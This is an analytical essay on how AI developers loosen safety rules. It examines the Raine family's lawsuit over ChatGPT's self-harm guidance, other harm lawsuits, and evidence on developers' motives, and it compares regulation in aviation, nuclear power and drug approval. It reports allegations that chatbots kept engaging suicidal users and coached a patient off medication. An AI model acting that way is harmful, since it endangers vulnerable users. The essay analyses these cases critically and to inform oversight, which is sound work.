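Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They amended the suit on 22 October to add the claim that the company had weakened its self-harm rules two months before he died, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI loosened the rules twice, in May 2024 and February 2025, to keep users talking to ChatGPT for longer.

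The lawyers quote the rules at length, so readers can compare the wording with the family's interpretation. From 2024 on, the rules come from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

| Date | What the rules told ChatGPT | How the family reads them |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | Refuse any discussion of suicide |
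| 8 May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources. Don't change or quit the conversation. Don't encourage or enable self-harm | Keep talking, whatever happens |
| 12 February 2025 | Be supportive and never change or quit the conversation. Take "extra care" in risky situations and try to prevent imminent harm. Don't encourage or enable self-harm | Self-harm is no longer banned content |

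The 2022 rule is narrower than the family claims. A teenager who writes that he feels hopeless isn't asking for content that promotes or depicts self-harm, so the rule doesn't clearly require a refusal. The rule more plausibly covers a request for help planning a suicide. The later rules still prohibited that kind of help, and the family's lawyers write that the 2024 version told ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests.

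It is also unclear what OpenAI removed in February 2025. The lawyers reproduce the 2022 list of inappropriate content, which includes self-harm, and the 2025 list of disallowed content, which doesn't. They don't reproduce a list from 2024, so the complaint doesn't establish which revision dropped self-harm.

The rules did become looser, though, because an instruction to take extra care leaves more to the model's judgement than an instruction to refuse. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that the 2024 rules contradicted each other, because they required ChatGPT to continue the conversation without enabling self-harm. A model could in principle do both by continuing to talk to the user while declining to help with a plan. But that is harder than refusing, and the family says ChatGPT repeatedly failed to do it.

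OpenAI may have had a good reason to drop flat refusals, since "I can't answer that" is a poor reply to someone in despair. In September 2025, a group of clinicians publicly recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by immediately saying that it isn't human and directing the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. The lawyers cite this advice against OpenAI. It suggests that the later rules were too loose, but it doesn't support restoring the 2022 refusal.

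### What the family offers as proof of motive

The lawyers' evidence that OpenAI wanted more engagement is mostly circumstantial. They allege that Sam Altman moved the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o up to 13 May 2024 after learning that Google would present a new model the next day. OpenAI published the new rules five days before the launch. The lawyers also say, citing press reports, that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week.

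Their account of the rule changes includes no internal message that gives engagement as the reason. They claim that OpenAI's own data showed a sharp rise in mental-health crises after May 2024, but "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it without first-hand knowledge.

They also offer two explanations that don't fit together well. One is that OpenAI deliberately removed a protection to keep users engaged. The other is that the rush to launch left too little time to notice that the new rules conflicted. Either would count as pressure, but a memo about longer sessions would support the first, while a record of a skipped review would support the second.

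The family's figures on Adam's use of ChatGPT are even weaker evidence of motive. The lawyers say he went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. They attribute this to the February rules, but his distress was growing over the same months and might have led him to use the chatbot more under any rules. Comparing many users' activity before and after the change would give better evidence of its effect. Even then, a rise in use wouldn't prove that OpenAI had changed the rules to increase use.

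### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

OpenAI's public response addresses Adam's death rather than its rules. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company says that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively and that it has given the court the transcripts under seal. The post doesn't mention the rule changes. In its court filing, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT didn't cause the death and that it urged him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also wrote that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it.

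Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* recounts that OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product. PC Gamer reported that Edelson called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI tried to find fault in everyone else. The 100 referrals contradict the family's case less than they seem to, because the lawyers accept that ChatGPT might mention help but say that it then continued the conversation. They count 1,275 mentions of suicide by the chatbot.

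On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge combined the suit with 11 others, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). The judge made no finding on whether the allegations are true and paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took over. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). When Hindustan Times listed the lawsuits against OpenAI that autumn, it reported no verdict or trial date. The claim about motive therefore remains an allegation, with no reported finding for or against it.

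A verdict might not settle why OpenAI rewrote its rules either. Most of the family's claims concern whether ChatGPT was defective, whether OpenAI was careless and whether it gave adequate warnings. A jury could find for the family on all of these without deciding OpenAI's motive, or find for OpenAI because it thinks something else caused the death.

Documents that become public during the lawsuits may be more informative. The plaintiffs expect to collect terabytes of data and question company staff in discovery, the stage when each side must hand over relevant records, according to their petition to combine the cases. An early draft of the 2024 rules with the drafters' comments would be much better evidence than anything now public.

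Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died after ChatGPT allegedly helped her stop taking her medication, and her parents sued OpenAI in October 2026. Their lawyers make the same comparison as the Raines' lawyers, pointing out that the Model Spec makes the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule but gives less weight to its guidance on medical advice, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI hadn't yet answered in court, and its spokesperson said Wan had used a model that the company has since discontinued.

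The comparison shows that OpenAI knew how to write a firm rule. It is weaker evidence that the company cared more about copyright than about lives, because few people suffer when a chatbot won't recite a song. By contrast, OpenAI says that over 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, so a total ban on medical answers would block a great many harmless questions. A narrower ban on plans for stopping prescribed drugs would block far fewer, so the parents have a stronger argument when they criticize OpenAI for lacking that rule.

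### When the developer changes its mind about users' rights

The February 2025 Model Spec also loosened rules that have little to do with self-harm. One of its aims was "maximizing users' autonomy", a phrase the Raines' lawyers quote. OpenAI said that people should be able to explore and debate controversial ideas without arbitrary restrictions. The new rules also allowed erotica and gore in some contexts.

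In March, OpenAI applied similar reasoning to images when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT. Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behaviour, said the company was moving away from blanket refusals in sensitive areas and focusing on preventing real-world harm. Users could now make pictures of public figures, who could opt out, and could include hateful symbols in educational or neutral settings. Jang argued that employees of AI companies shouldn't decide what people may create.

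OpenAI's case for these changes rests largely on a judgement about what users are entitled to decide, and error rates can't settle that. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 pictures of politicians, of which 950 are obvious satire and 50 are deceptive fakes. Every block is correct if the rules forbid all such pictures. If the company then labels satire as harmless and allows it, 950 of those blocks become false positives, and the measured error rate rises from zero to 95% without any change to the filter. The company can't cite the 95% as its reason for allowing satire, because the figure is a result of that decision.

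Safety tests can still help with part of the decision by showing how often the generator produces a convincing fake when a user asks for satire, or whether people can tell the two apart. But they can't show how to weigh a voter's freedom to mock a politician against the politician's wish not to appear in the picture. An appeal to users' autonomy doesn't settle that either, because the politician isn't the user.

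The argument from autonomy is reasonably strong for an adult who wants to argue about immigration or draw a rude cartoon, but weak for a 16-year-old in crisis. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty in its rules, which described requests for self-harm instructions as a "direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm".

OpenAI published the February rules about three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, when his allies were accusing AI companies of censoring conservatives. The company denied that it was trying to please the new administration and said it had long believed in giving users more control. The timing fits either explanation, so it is more useful to check whether the company applies its principle when doing so is unpopular or expensive. If a company cites user control only when removing restrictions that its customers or the government dislike, it probably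 isn't basing its decisions on that principle.

### Meta's internal messages

Critics have somewhat more direct evidence about Meta. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported, based on interviews with people inside the company, that Mark Zuckerberg had pushed staff to loosen the limits on its chatbots because he feared losing to rivals. In January 2026, Reuters described internal records that New Mexico's attorney general had cited in a child-safety lawsuit against Meta. According to the state, notes from early 2024 recorded that Zuckerberg wanted the chatbots to be less restrictive than staff had proposed and the policy to be presented in terms of choice and non-censorship. Some of the company's child-safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots.

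Meta replied that the state had picked its excerpts misleadingly, and that the same records showed Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. That is a fair point about his aims, but it doesn't contradict the claim that he wanted looser rules for adults.

Notes made at the time are usually better evidence of motive than a later blog post, because the people who wrote them weren't trying to persuade the public. They are also more revealing if they record the decision-maker's view. But Zuckerberg's wish for fewer restrictions wasn't necessarily about revenue. He may have believed in non-censorship, wanted to beat his rivals, or both. The press report adds the competitive motive missing from the notes, but it relies on sources whose names and interests readers don't know.

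Lawyers choose which messages to quote, and a large company produces enough messages to make almost any motive look likely. Suppose staff write 5,000 messages about a filter, and each message has a 0.1% chance of urging a looser setting for the sake of growth if the company acts on evidence, or a 1% chance if it gives in to pressure. Lawyers would find at least one such message 99.3% of the time in the first company and practically always in the second, so a single damning quotation barely distinguishes the two. The total would distinguish them much better, at about 5 messages against 50, but neither side in a lawsuit has much reason to publish a fair count.

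### Less time for testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days, sometimes less than a week, with its most powerful models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Some researchers at the company said it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as models helping with biological weapons. OpenAI insisted that it still gave priority to safety and pointed to its automated tools and to tests on nearly finished models.

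The testers were well placed to know how many days they got, but less able to know what other teams were doing. People whose job is testing will also want more time for it. Readers can't tell how many testers agreed, because the sources are anonymous.

OpenAI's answer could account for some of the reduction. A company that automates tests that used to take a month can do the same work in a day, and it doesn't need to repeat every test for a small update. But automation mostly speeds up tests that already exist, and looking for new kinds of failure still takes a person time. The number of days is therefore a rough measure. It would help to know which tests OpenAI dropped, shortened or replaced.

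The Raines' lawyers found a gap of this kind in figures OpenAI published with GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm test when asked one question at a time, but 73.5% when tested over several rounds of conversation. The lawyers infer that OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions, although people confide in a chatbot over many messages. If they are right, the important fault was the test's design, and a longer testing period would have helped only if testers had used it to try longer conversations.

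The lawyers' account of a one-week review for GPT-4o relies on earlier press coverage, so it may share some sources with the newspaper's report about later models. That would make it weaker confirmation of the report than separate records, such as dated test logs.

### Staff who leave

Several of OpenAI's safety researchers left around the launch of GPT-4o. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on how to control more powerful future AI, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had struggled to get enough computing power, even though OpenAI had publicly promised 20% of its capacity for safety research. William Saunders, a research engineer, said shipping dates had made safety work "rushed and not very solid".

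Leike knew how much computing power his team received, so he is a strong witness on that point, but he is a weaker one on why OpenAI rewrote its rules about suicide, since his team worked on a different problem. The lawyers use his words to support an account of the company's general priorities, not of why it loosened any particular rule.

Former employees may have grievances, new employers or causes to promote. Leike, for example, soon joined Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. But critics can also lose money by speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told reporters in 2025 that the AI companies are "all in a rush". When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take them. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, but sincere people can still be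 wrong about why a decision was made if they didn't see it being made.

Employees who stay have salaries and shares to protect, so their silence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. When Altman was asked about the departures in April 2025, he replied that there are different views about AI safety and pointed to OpenAI's track record. He has more access to internal information than any former employee, but he also has more to lose by admitting a fault.

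Agreement among former employees is stronger evidence if they saw different things. Leike and Saunders both left OpenAI in 2024, and many of the criticisms from that time concern the same launch. Steven Adler and David Robinson criticised OpenAI's handling of mental-health risks and its habit of fixing problems only after they emerge. Their accounts add more because they worked on other matters and Robinson left much later. Still, none of the four has publicly described a meeting at which OpenAI chose to loosen a particular safeguard for commercial reasons.

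### What the dates can show

Critics often infer a motive from timing. They suspect competition when a relaxation follows a rival's launch, though a developer can claim to have learned something if it follows a new test result. In its March 2026 article on looser guardrails, Axios cited a warning from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions. His warning deserves some weight because he leads one of the competing developers, but Axios didn't compare the dates of relaxations with the dates of launches.

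Launches are so frequent that many relaxations will closely follow one by chance. If a company's rivals together release 24 important models a year at random times, there is a 37% chance that at least one came out in the week before any given date. Critics may also count launches that come after a relaxation. In the Raine case, Google's event came six days after OpenAI published the new rules, and the lawyers' theory is that OpenAI anticipated it. Counting launches up to a week before or after a relaxation raises the chance of finding at least one to 60%, even if the company pays no attention to its rivals.

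Timing is similarly hard to interpret when a change coincides with the developer's own launch, as Anthropic's security change of May 2025 did. OpenAI published its 2024 rules five days before launching GPT-4o and announced its image policy along with its new image generator. Those dates are consistent with either a careful review or a hurried one.

Outsiders usually know when a company announced a change, not when it decided on it. Axios reported that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours after the Defense Department had cut its use of Claude. The two sides can hardly have negotiated the whole deal in those hours, so OpenAI must have been willing to make one earlier. Similarly, a developer that announces a looser safety constraint the day after a rival's launch may have been preparing the change for months. Dated drafts and test reports would show whether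 staff had the evidence before the decision or looked for it afterwards.

### Whether changes run both ways

A company that follows the evidence should tighten safeguards after bad news as readily as it loosens them after good news. OpenAI and Anthropic have each done some of both. OpenAI added parental controls after the Raine family sued, relaxed ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions that autumn and later introduced a stricter version for teenagers. Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cyber filter in the summer of 2026 and loosened its biology filter five weeks later.

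Tightening can also be a response to pressure. Anthropic changed the cyber filter after a government order, and OpenAI announced the parental controls in the weeks after a lawsuit. A company that gave in to whoever complained loudest would also loosen some safeguards and tighten others. The most informative cases are those where a company tightens a safeguard before anyone outside has complained. OpenAI's pause of its long-horizon model seems to be one, because the company acted on what it saw during internal use and told the public weeks later.

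The Raines' lawyers treat the looser rules as proof that OpenAI puts engagement first, and they see the same motive behind the parental controls, which they dismiss as public relations. They may be right about both. But if a critic would reach the same conclusion whether the company loosened or tightened its rules, the direction of the change isn't evidence for that conclusion. The lawyers do say they would count restoring the old refusal rule as a sincere step.

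Whether a developer mostly loosens or mostly tightens its constraints depends on how strict they were at launch, as well as on how honestly it reads its data. A developer that launches with a deliberately strict filter should mostly loosen it later, as Anthropic did with biology, while one that launches with too few protections should mostly tighten them.

A better check is to ask what the company would have done if the same test had gone the other way. Outsiders can rarely observe this for a single decision, but they could learn something from how many proposed relaxations a company drops after testing. Suppose a company tests ten proposals and 40% of such proposals are unsafe. If it acts on the results, the chance that it drops none is only 0.6%. If only 5% are unsafe, the chance rises to 60%, so dropping none would prove little about a company that proposes only cautious changes. Developers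 usually announce the changes they make and keep quiet about those they reject. OpenAI's plan for erotica was an exception because Altman had already announced it.

### Counting changes across companies

A log of many changes could reveal patterns that a single case can't. The Midas Project, a group that campaigns for more accountability at AI companies, runs a log called Watchtower, which records changes to companies' published policies, including changes the companies didn't announce. Such a log makes it harder for a company to rewrite a promise unnoticed, and it gives researchers dates and wording that don't depend on the company's account.

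Small numbers limit what anyone can conclude from the dates. Suppose a researcher finds eight comparable relaxations and checks whether a rival launched a model in the week before each. At a chance rate of 37%, about three of the eight would follow a launch. Six or more would do so by chance only about 3% of the time, so the researcher would need at least six to consider chance an unlikely explanation. Even if competition raised the rate to 60%, the researcher would find fewer than six, and so miss the effect, about 68% of the time.

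Adding more companies would help, but their records aren't equally complete. Anthropic publishes a detailed changelog, so a tracker will find more relaxations there than at a company that publishes only a vague policy, or none. A log of policy texts also misses most changes to filters and training, where users feel a relaxation first. Researchers also have to judge whether each change loosens or tightens a policy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy weakened the promise to pause but added new reports, so one researcher could count it as a relaxation and another as mixed.

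Researchers could reduce some of these problems by choosing the list of launches and the length of the window before looking at any dates, and by having people who don't know those dates classify each change. They would still depend on what companies choose to publish. If a company announces the relaxations it can support with good test results and makes the others quietly, even a carefully built log will make the company's decisions look better founded than they were.

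## Procedures that require a relaxation to be justified

In aviation and nuclear power, unlike in AI, a company that wants a looser safety rule must submit evidence to a regulator and wait for a decision. The regulator doesn't have to work out whether the company is motivated by money, because it judges the evidence either way. In another model, used in medicine, the regulator reviews its own restriction and decides whether patients still need it.

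### Twin-engine aircraft over oceans

A twin-engine plane that loses an engine over the ocean has to reach an airport on the remaining engine. From 1953, US rules kept these planes within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at the speed they can fly on one engine. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later loosened the limit, allowing 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, up to 120 minutes in 1985, 180 minutes in 1988 and 207 minutes for some North Pacific flights in 2000, according to its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007).

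Airlines wanted these changes because more direct routes save time and fuel, and the FAA acknowledges "increasing pressure from the airline industry". The agency probably would not have loosened the rule when it did if the airlines hadn't asked. But engine reliability determined how far the agency loosened it. The current limits, in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, depend on how often engines shut down in flight.

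| Longest flying time from an airport | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 |

The rate is a 12-month average across all planes in the world with the same combination of airframe and engine. Together, these planes must normally have logged at least 250,000 engine-hours. If their rate is between 0.02 and 0.05, the manufacturer must also list the corrections that would bring it down to 0.02. The FAA can approve exceptions to these limits.

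The required record of 250,000 engine-hours is long enough that an unreliable engine is unlikely to qualify for 180 minutes by luck. A rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours would produce an average of five shutdowns over that period. If the true rate were 0.05, the average would be 12.5, and five or fewer would occur only about 1.5% of the time.

The limits on engine shutdown rates also tighten faster than the allowed flying time increases. Suppose a flight lasts ten hours, the engines fail independently, and the plane always needs the maximum time to reach an airport. At the 120-minute limit, the chance of losing both engines is about 1 in 10 million. At the 180-minute limit, it is about 1 in 42 million, because the lower shutdown rate makes both the first and the second failure less likely. Independence is the weakest assumption here, since a mechanic who makes the same mistake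 on both engines could cause both to fail. The FAA therefore also restricts maintenance on both engines at once.

An airline needs its own approval even if the plane is reliable. Under the 1988 guidance, an airline normally needed a year's experience with the plane before it could fly 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at 120 minutes before it could fly 180. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) explains that the airline must show the risk remains acceptable, and the head of the FAA must find that safety is adequate.

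After approving a plane, the FAA keeps monitoring engine shutdowns worldwide. If the rate rises above the target, it asks the manufacturers how they will fix the problem, and it can order repairs or withdraw the approval. Extended flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. The FAA gives its own requirements much of the credit, though engine makers also had commercial reasons to build more reliable engines.

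The FAA has also used the evidence to tighten its rules. In 2007, it extended many of them to passenger planes with three or four engines that fly more than 180 minutes from an airport. Some operators objected that 35 years of experience showed this was unnecessary. The FAA replied that airlines were flying over more remote regions while airports there were closing, and that any plane may have to land early because of a fire or a loss of cabin pressure. But it exempted cargo planes with more than two engines from most of the new rules because it couldn't justify the cost.

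### Changes at nuclear plants

The operator of a US nuclear plant must meet many requirements to keep its licence, such as testing a valve at set intervals. If the operator thinks one is too strict, it can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to change the requirement. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes how the operator can make its case.

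The operator estimates how much the change would add to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core.

| Added chance of core damage per reactor per year | NRC's usual response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers the request, usually without needing the plant's total risk |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Doesn't normally consider it |

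The operator must also estimate the added chance of a large release of radioactive material before people nearby can get to safety. The limits for this are ten times stricter. Even if the estimates are within the limits, the operator has to keep adequate safety margins and several layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't cause a disaster. The benefits must also be in proportion to any added risk.

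The NRC is willing to loosen its rules, and one of its aims in using these estimates is to "reduce unnecessary conservatism". It says it could in theory have let operators drop any measure not needed for adequate protection, if the measure cost too much or did little for safety. But it chose to allow only small increases in risk, because the estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry.

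The NRC also expects operators to track the combined effect of successive changes. Ten changes that each add 0.9 in a million would all qualify for the easiest category, but together they add 9 in a million. AI developers can loosen a filter gradually too. If each of ten updates raises the miss rate by a tenth, no single update looks alarming, but the final filter misses 2.6 times as many harmful requests as the original. A developer that compares each version only with the previous one would never report that figure.

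Operators can submit several changes as a package, but if any change increases risk, they must estimate the effect of each one separately. They also can't offset a higher risk from likely accidents with a lower risk from unlikely ones. Under a similar rule, Anthropic would have had to separately assess the effect of dropping its promise to pause and the benefits of its new Risk Reports.

Under the guide, the operator has the burden of proof, and NRC staff make an "independent judgment" on the whole application. The data and methods should be available for public review. If the estimates are uncertain, the NRC expects the operator to introduce the change gradually. Afterwards, the operator has to monitor the affected equipment closely enough to catch any decline before it endangers the plant, then find the cause and correct it. The operator keeps the monitoring results on site for inspection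 but doesn't have to send them to the NRC.

These limits leave a lot of room for judgement. The NRC calls them approximate, compliance with the guide is voluntary, and an operator slightly over a limit can argue that the calculation leaves out some benefits. The main difference from an AI company's internal review is that the people who judge these arguments don't work for the company that wants the change.

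### The end of the clozapine programme

Clozapine treats severe schizophrenia in people whom other drugs haven't helped enough. It can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore required doctors, pharmacies and patients to enrol in a programme and report blood-test results to it. The FDA (2025) ended the programme on 13 June 2025.

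The FDA investigated whether clozapine's risk had changed since it approved the drug in 1989, whether health workers now knew more about the risk, and how often they tested patients' blood. It found from studies covering 20 years of data that the risk is highest in the first months of treatment and never disappears. The drug hadn't become safer, but the FDA found that doctors understand the risk better and that training is more widespread. It concluded that the label's warnings were now enough, but it still recommends the blood tests.

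A restriction can become unnecessary while the danger remains. In an invented example, 80 of every 10,000 patients on clozapine develop severe neutropenia, and doctors properly monitor 95% of patients with the programme and 90% without it. The programme gives only about four of the 80 an earlier warning. If its paperwork keeps 200 other people from getting a drug they badly need, it may do more harm than good. The FDA had heard from patients and caregivers that the real programme sometimes made clozapine harder to get.

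The legal test also differs from those in aviation and nuclear power. The U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* lets the FDA require such a programme when the agency decides it is "necessary" for a drug's benefits to outweigh its risks. If the programme stops being necessary, the case for keeping it disappears, even if nobody has shown that the drug is safer.

According to *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development*, a guide from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the FDA must also consult its advisers at least once a year about one or more drugs with restrictions of this kind. It has to ask, among other things, whether the restrictions unduly limit patients' access. AI developers could review their strictest filters on a similar schedule, which would make them less likely to notice false positives only when customers threaten to leave.

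The advisers met about clozapine on 19 November 2024. The FDA's *Joint Meeting of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024) lists their questions, including how confident they were that doctors would keep testing patients without the programme. They voted 14 to 1 against the need for the reporting rules, and by the same margin against the training requirement, according to Psychiatric News' *FDA Panel Votes 14-1 Against Clozapine* (2024). One adviser, the epidemiologist Sascha Dublin, hoped for ways to support monitoring without a "punitive and technocratic approach". The FDA often follows such votes but doesn't have to. On 24 February 2025, it stopped expecting people to take part in the programme, according to the FDA's *Information on Clozapine* (2025).

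The programme had never been fully in force because of technical and operational problems, according to Citeline's *Is A Clozapine REMS Still Needed?*. This helped the FDA see how doctors behave when nobody strictly enforces the rules, but made it harder to tell how many patients a fully working programme would have protected. Ending the programme ended a source of information, because doctors no longer send it their patients' test results. The FDA still collects reports of side effects, and US law lets it impose a new programme if new safety information justifies one.

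| | Twin-engine flights | Nuclear plant changes | Clozapine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to make the case | The manufacturer and the airline | The plant operator | The FDA, which needs a reason to keep the programme |
| What was fixed in advance | Shutdown rates and required experience | Limits on added risk | A legal test and published questions, but no numerical limit |
| Who decides | The FAA | The NRC | The FDA, after hearing its advisers |
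| What happens if it goes wrong | The FAA can withdraw approval | The operator must correct the problem | The FDA can impose a new programme |

### What AI laws require

California was the first US state to require large AI developers to explain changes to their safety frameworks. Its governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. The duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version "and a justification for that modification within 30 days", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

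A company can therefore loosen its framework first, as long as it explains why within a month. No official has to find the reason adequate before the change takes effect, and a statement that competitors have weaker rules would seem to be enough. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company this duty covers. A penalty of that size may get companies to publish something, but it wouldn't deter one that expects to earn far more from the relaxation.

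The law does make some false reasons riskier to give. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, and bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A company that invents a test result to justify a relaxation could break the law. But a prosecutor would find it much harder to prove that a company didn't believe its vague claim that the remaining risk was acceptable.

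The duty to explain also applies only to material changes, and the company is the first to judge whether a change is material. In 2025, before the law took effect, Anthropic narrowed its definition of who might steal its models and called this a "minor revision". If a company described a similar change as immaterial today, it might publish no justification, and outsiders would have to notice the change themselves.

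The law also covers only catastrophic risks, so it wouldn't have required OpenAI to justify its looser rules on mental health or erotica. Even for biological weapons, a developer can loosen a filter without changing its framework if the framework commits it only to "appropriate" safeguards. Developers must publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified model, but the basic contents that the National Law Review lists, such as the release date and intended uses, don't include how often a filter misses harmful requests.

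Companies often justify loosening by pointing to their rivals, and the law limits this argument. When a company considers whether a model creates a catastrophic risk, it can leave out information that is already public in a similar form, but only if that information is available from "a source other than a foundation model", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.) A company can therefore ignore what anyone could find in a textbook, but it must still count what people can learn only from a rival's chatbot. The law doesn't stop a company from citing its rivals when it explains a change to its framework.

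Anthropic's changelog and its announcement of version 3.0 are the closest thing to a public record of such justifications, but the law may not have required them. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with the California law and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. A company with two documents can meet its legal duties with one while loosening the more ambitious promises in the other.

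New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's approach. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

European officials have more power. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it agree to record how and why they change their frameworks and to give the new text to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind the code is binding, and it lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can also require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can therefore reject a developer's reasoning, but unlike the FAA, it doesn't have to approve a relaxation beforehand.

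### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. By November, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors.

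An embedded evaluator could examine the evidence before a company loosens a constraint, which California law doesn't provide for. METR's correction to Anthropic's August Risk Report shows how useful such access can be. But an evaluator who can't publish an objection gives the public little protection. METR and Redwood, for example, accepted limits on what they could publish about OpenAI's monitoring.

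An auditor's findings also depend on what the auditor is asked to check. If the auditor checks only whether a company follows its own framework, the company can loosen the framework, follow the looser version and pass. The scope of the audit matters in the same way when state law requires the audit, as it does in Illinois. An audit would come closer to the NRC's review if the auditor also had to decide whether the company had shown that the looser rule was safe enough.

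### Do AI developers have enough data?

AI developers can reply that aviation and nuclear regulators have failure statistics that don't exist for AI, which is a strong objection to copying the aviation rules. Engines shut down often enough for the FAA to count, and a single shutdown rarely kills anyone. No AI-assisted epidemic has happened, and nobody can wait for several epidemics to measure how often a filter fails to prevent one.

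The objection is weaker for nuclear power, because the NRC's limits don't come from counting accidents. If changes at 100 reactors each added a one-in-a-million yearly chance of core damage, they would cause one extra accident every 10,000 years on average. Operators estimate such small risks by modelling the sequence of failures that would lead to an accident and combining data on how often each part fails.

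An AI developer could attempt something similar. Suppose 100 people a year seriously try to use a model to make a weapon. The filter misses 1% of them, account monitoring misses 10% of those, and 1% of the people who get past both succeed. The chance that someone succeeds in a given year is then about 1 in 1,000. If whatever gets past the filter always gets past the monitoring too, the chance rises to about 1 in 100. These numbers are invented, and real estimates would be very uncertain, but because the risk depends so much on whether the monitoring works independently of the filter, a developer who wants to loosen the filter should test that first.

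Such estimates are less reliable for AI than for a power plant, because attackers look for ways around a filter and more training can give a model new abilities, which makes old test results less relevant. But nuclear plants can also fail in unforeseen ways, so the NRC requires several layers of protection in addition to a low risk estimate. If AI developers know less about their risks, that is a reason to require wider safety margins before they loosen a constraint, rather than to accept less proof.

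Aviation also has a procedure for planes without a service record, which the FAA introduced with the Boeing 777. The manufacturer must show that it has removed the flaws that caused problems in its earlier planes. It must also test the new plane thoroughly, including on the longest permitted flights with one engine off, and report and correct problems before and after approval. AI developers could likewise test each new model against the failures of earlier ones, as OpenAI did before it restored access to its long-horizon model. But a much more capable AI model differs more from its predecessor than a new plane does from the manufacturer's earlier ones, so past failures are a poorer guide to new ones in AI.

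Many relaxations don't involve such rare disasters. OpenAI can measure how often ChatGPT mishandles a conversation about suicide, and Anthropic can measure how many of a set of harmful biology requests a filter misses. For these changes, developers have enough data to set a limit in advance, even if they can't calculate the chance of a catastrophe. The FDA set no numerical limit for clozapine, but it still had to say what it was investigating and hear from outside experts before it ended the programme.

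A more practical objection is that formal approval takes time. Almost seven months passed between the advisers' vote on clozapine and the end of the programme, while Anthropic loosened its biology filter about two months after launch. If Anthropic had needed approval, students and patients might have had to use a weaker model for several more months. Reviewers would also need rare expertise, and many of the people who have it work for the companies.

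The NRC reduces this problem by asking for less analysis when a change adds very little risk. An AI regulator could similarly let companies unblock questions about household bleach immediately but require a measured miss rate and an outside review before they loosen a filter on virology. Someone other than the developer would have to define the categories, because a company in a hurry has an incentive to call its changes minor.
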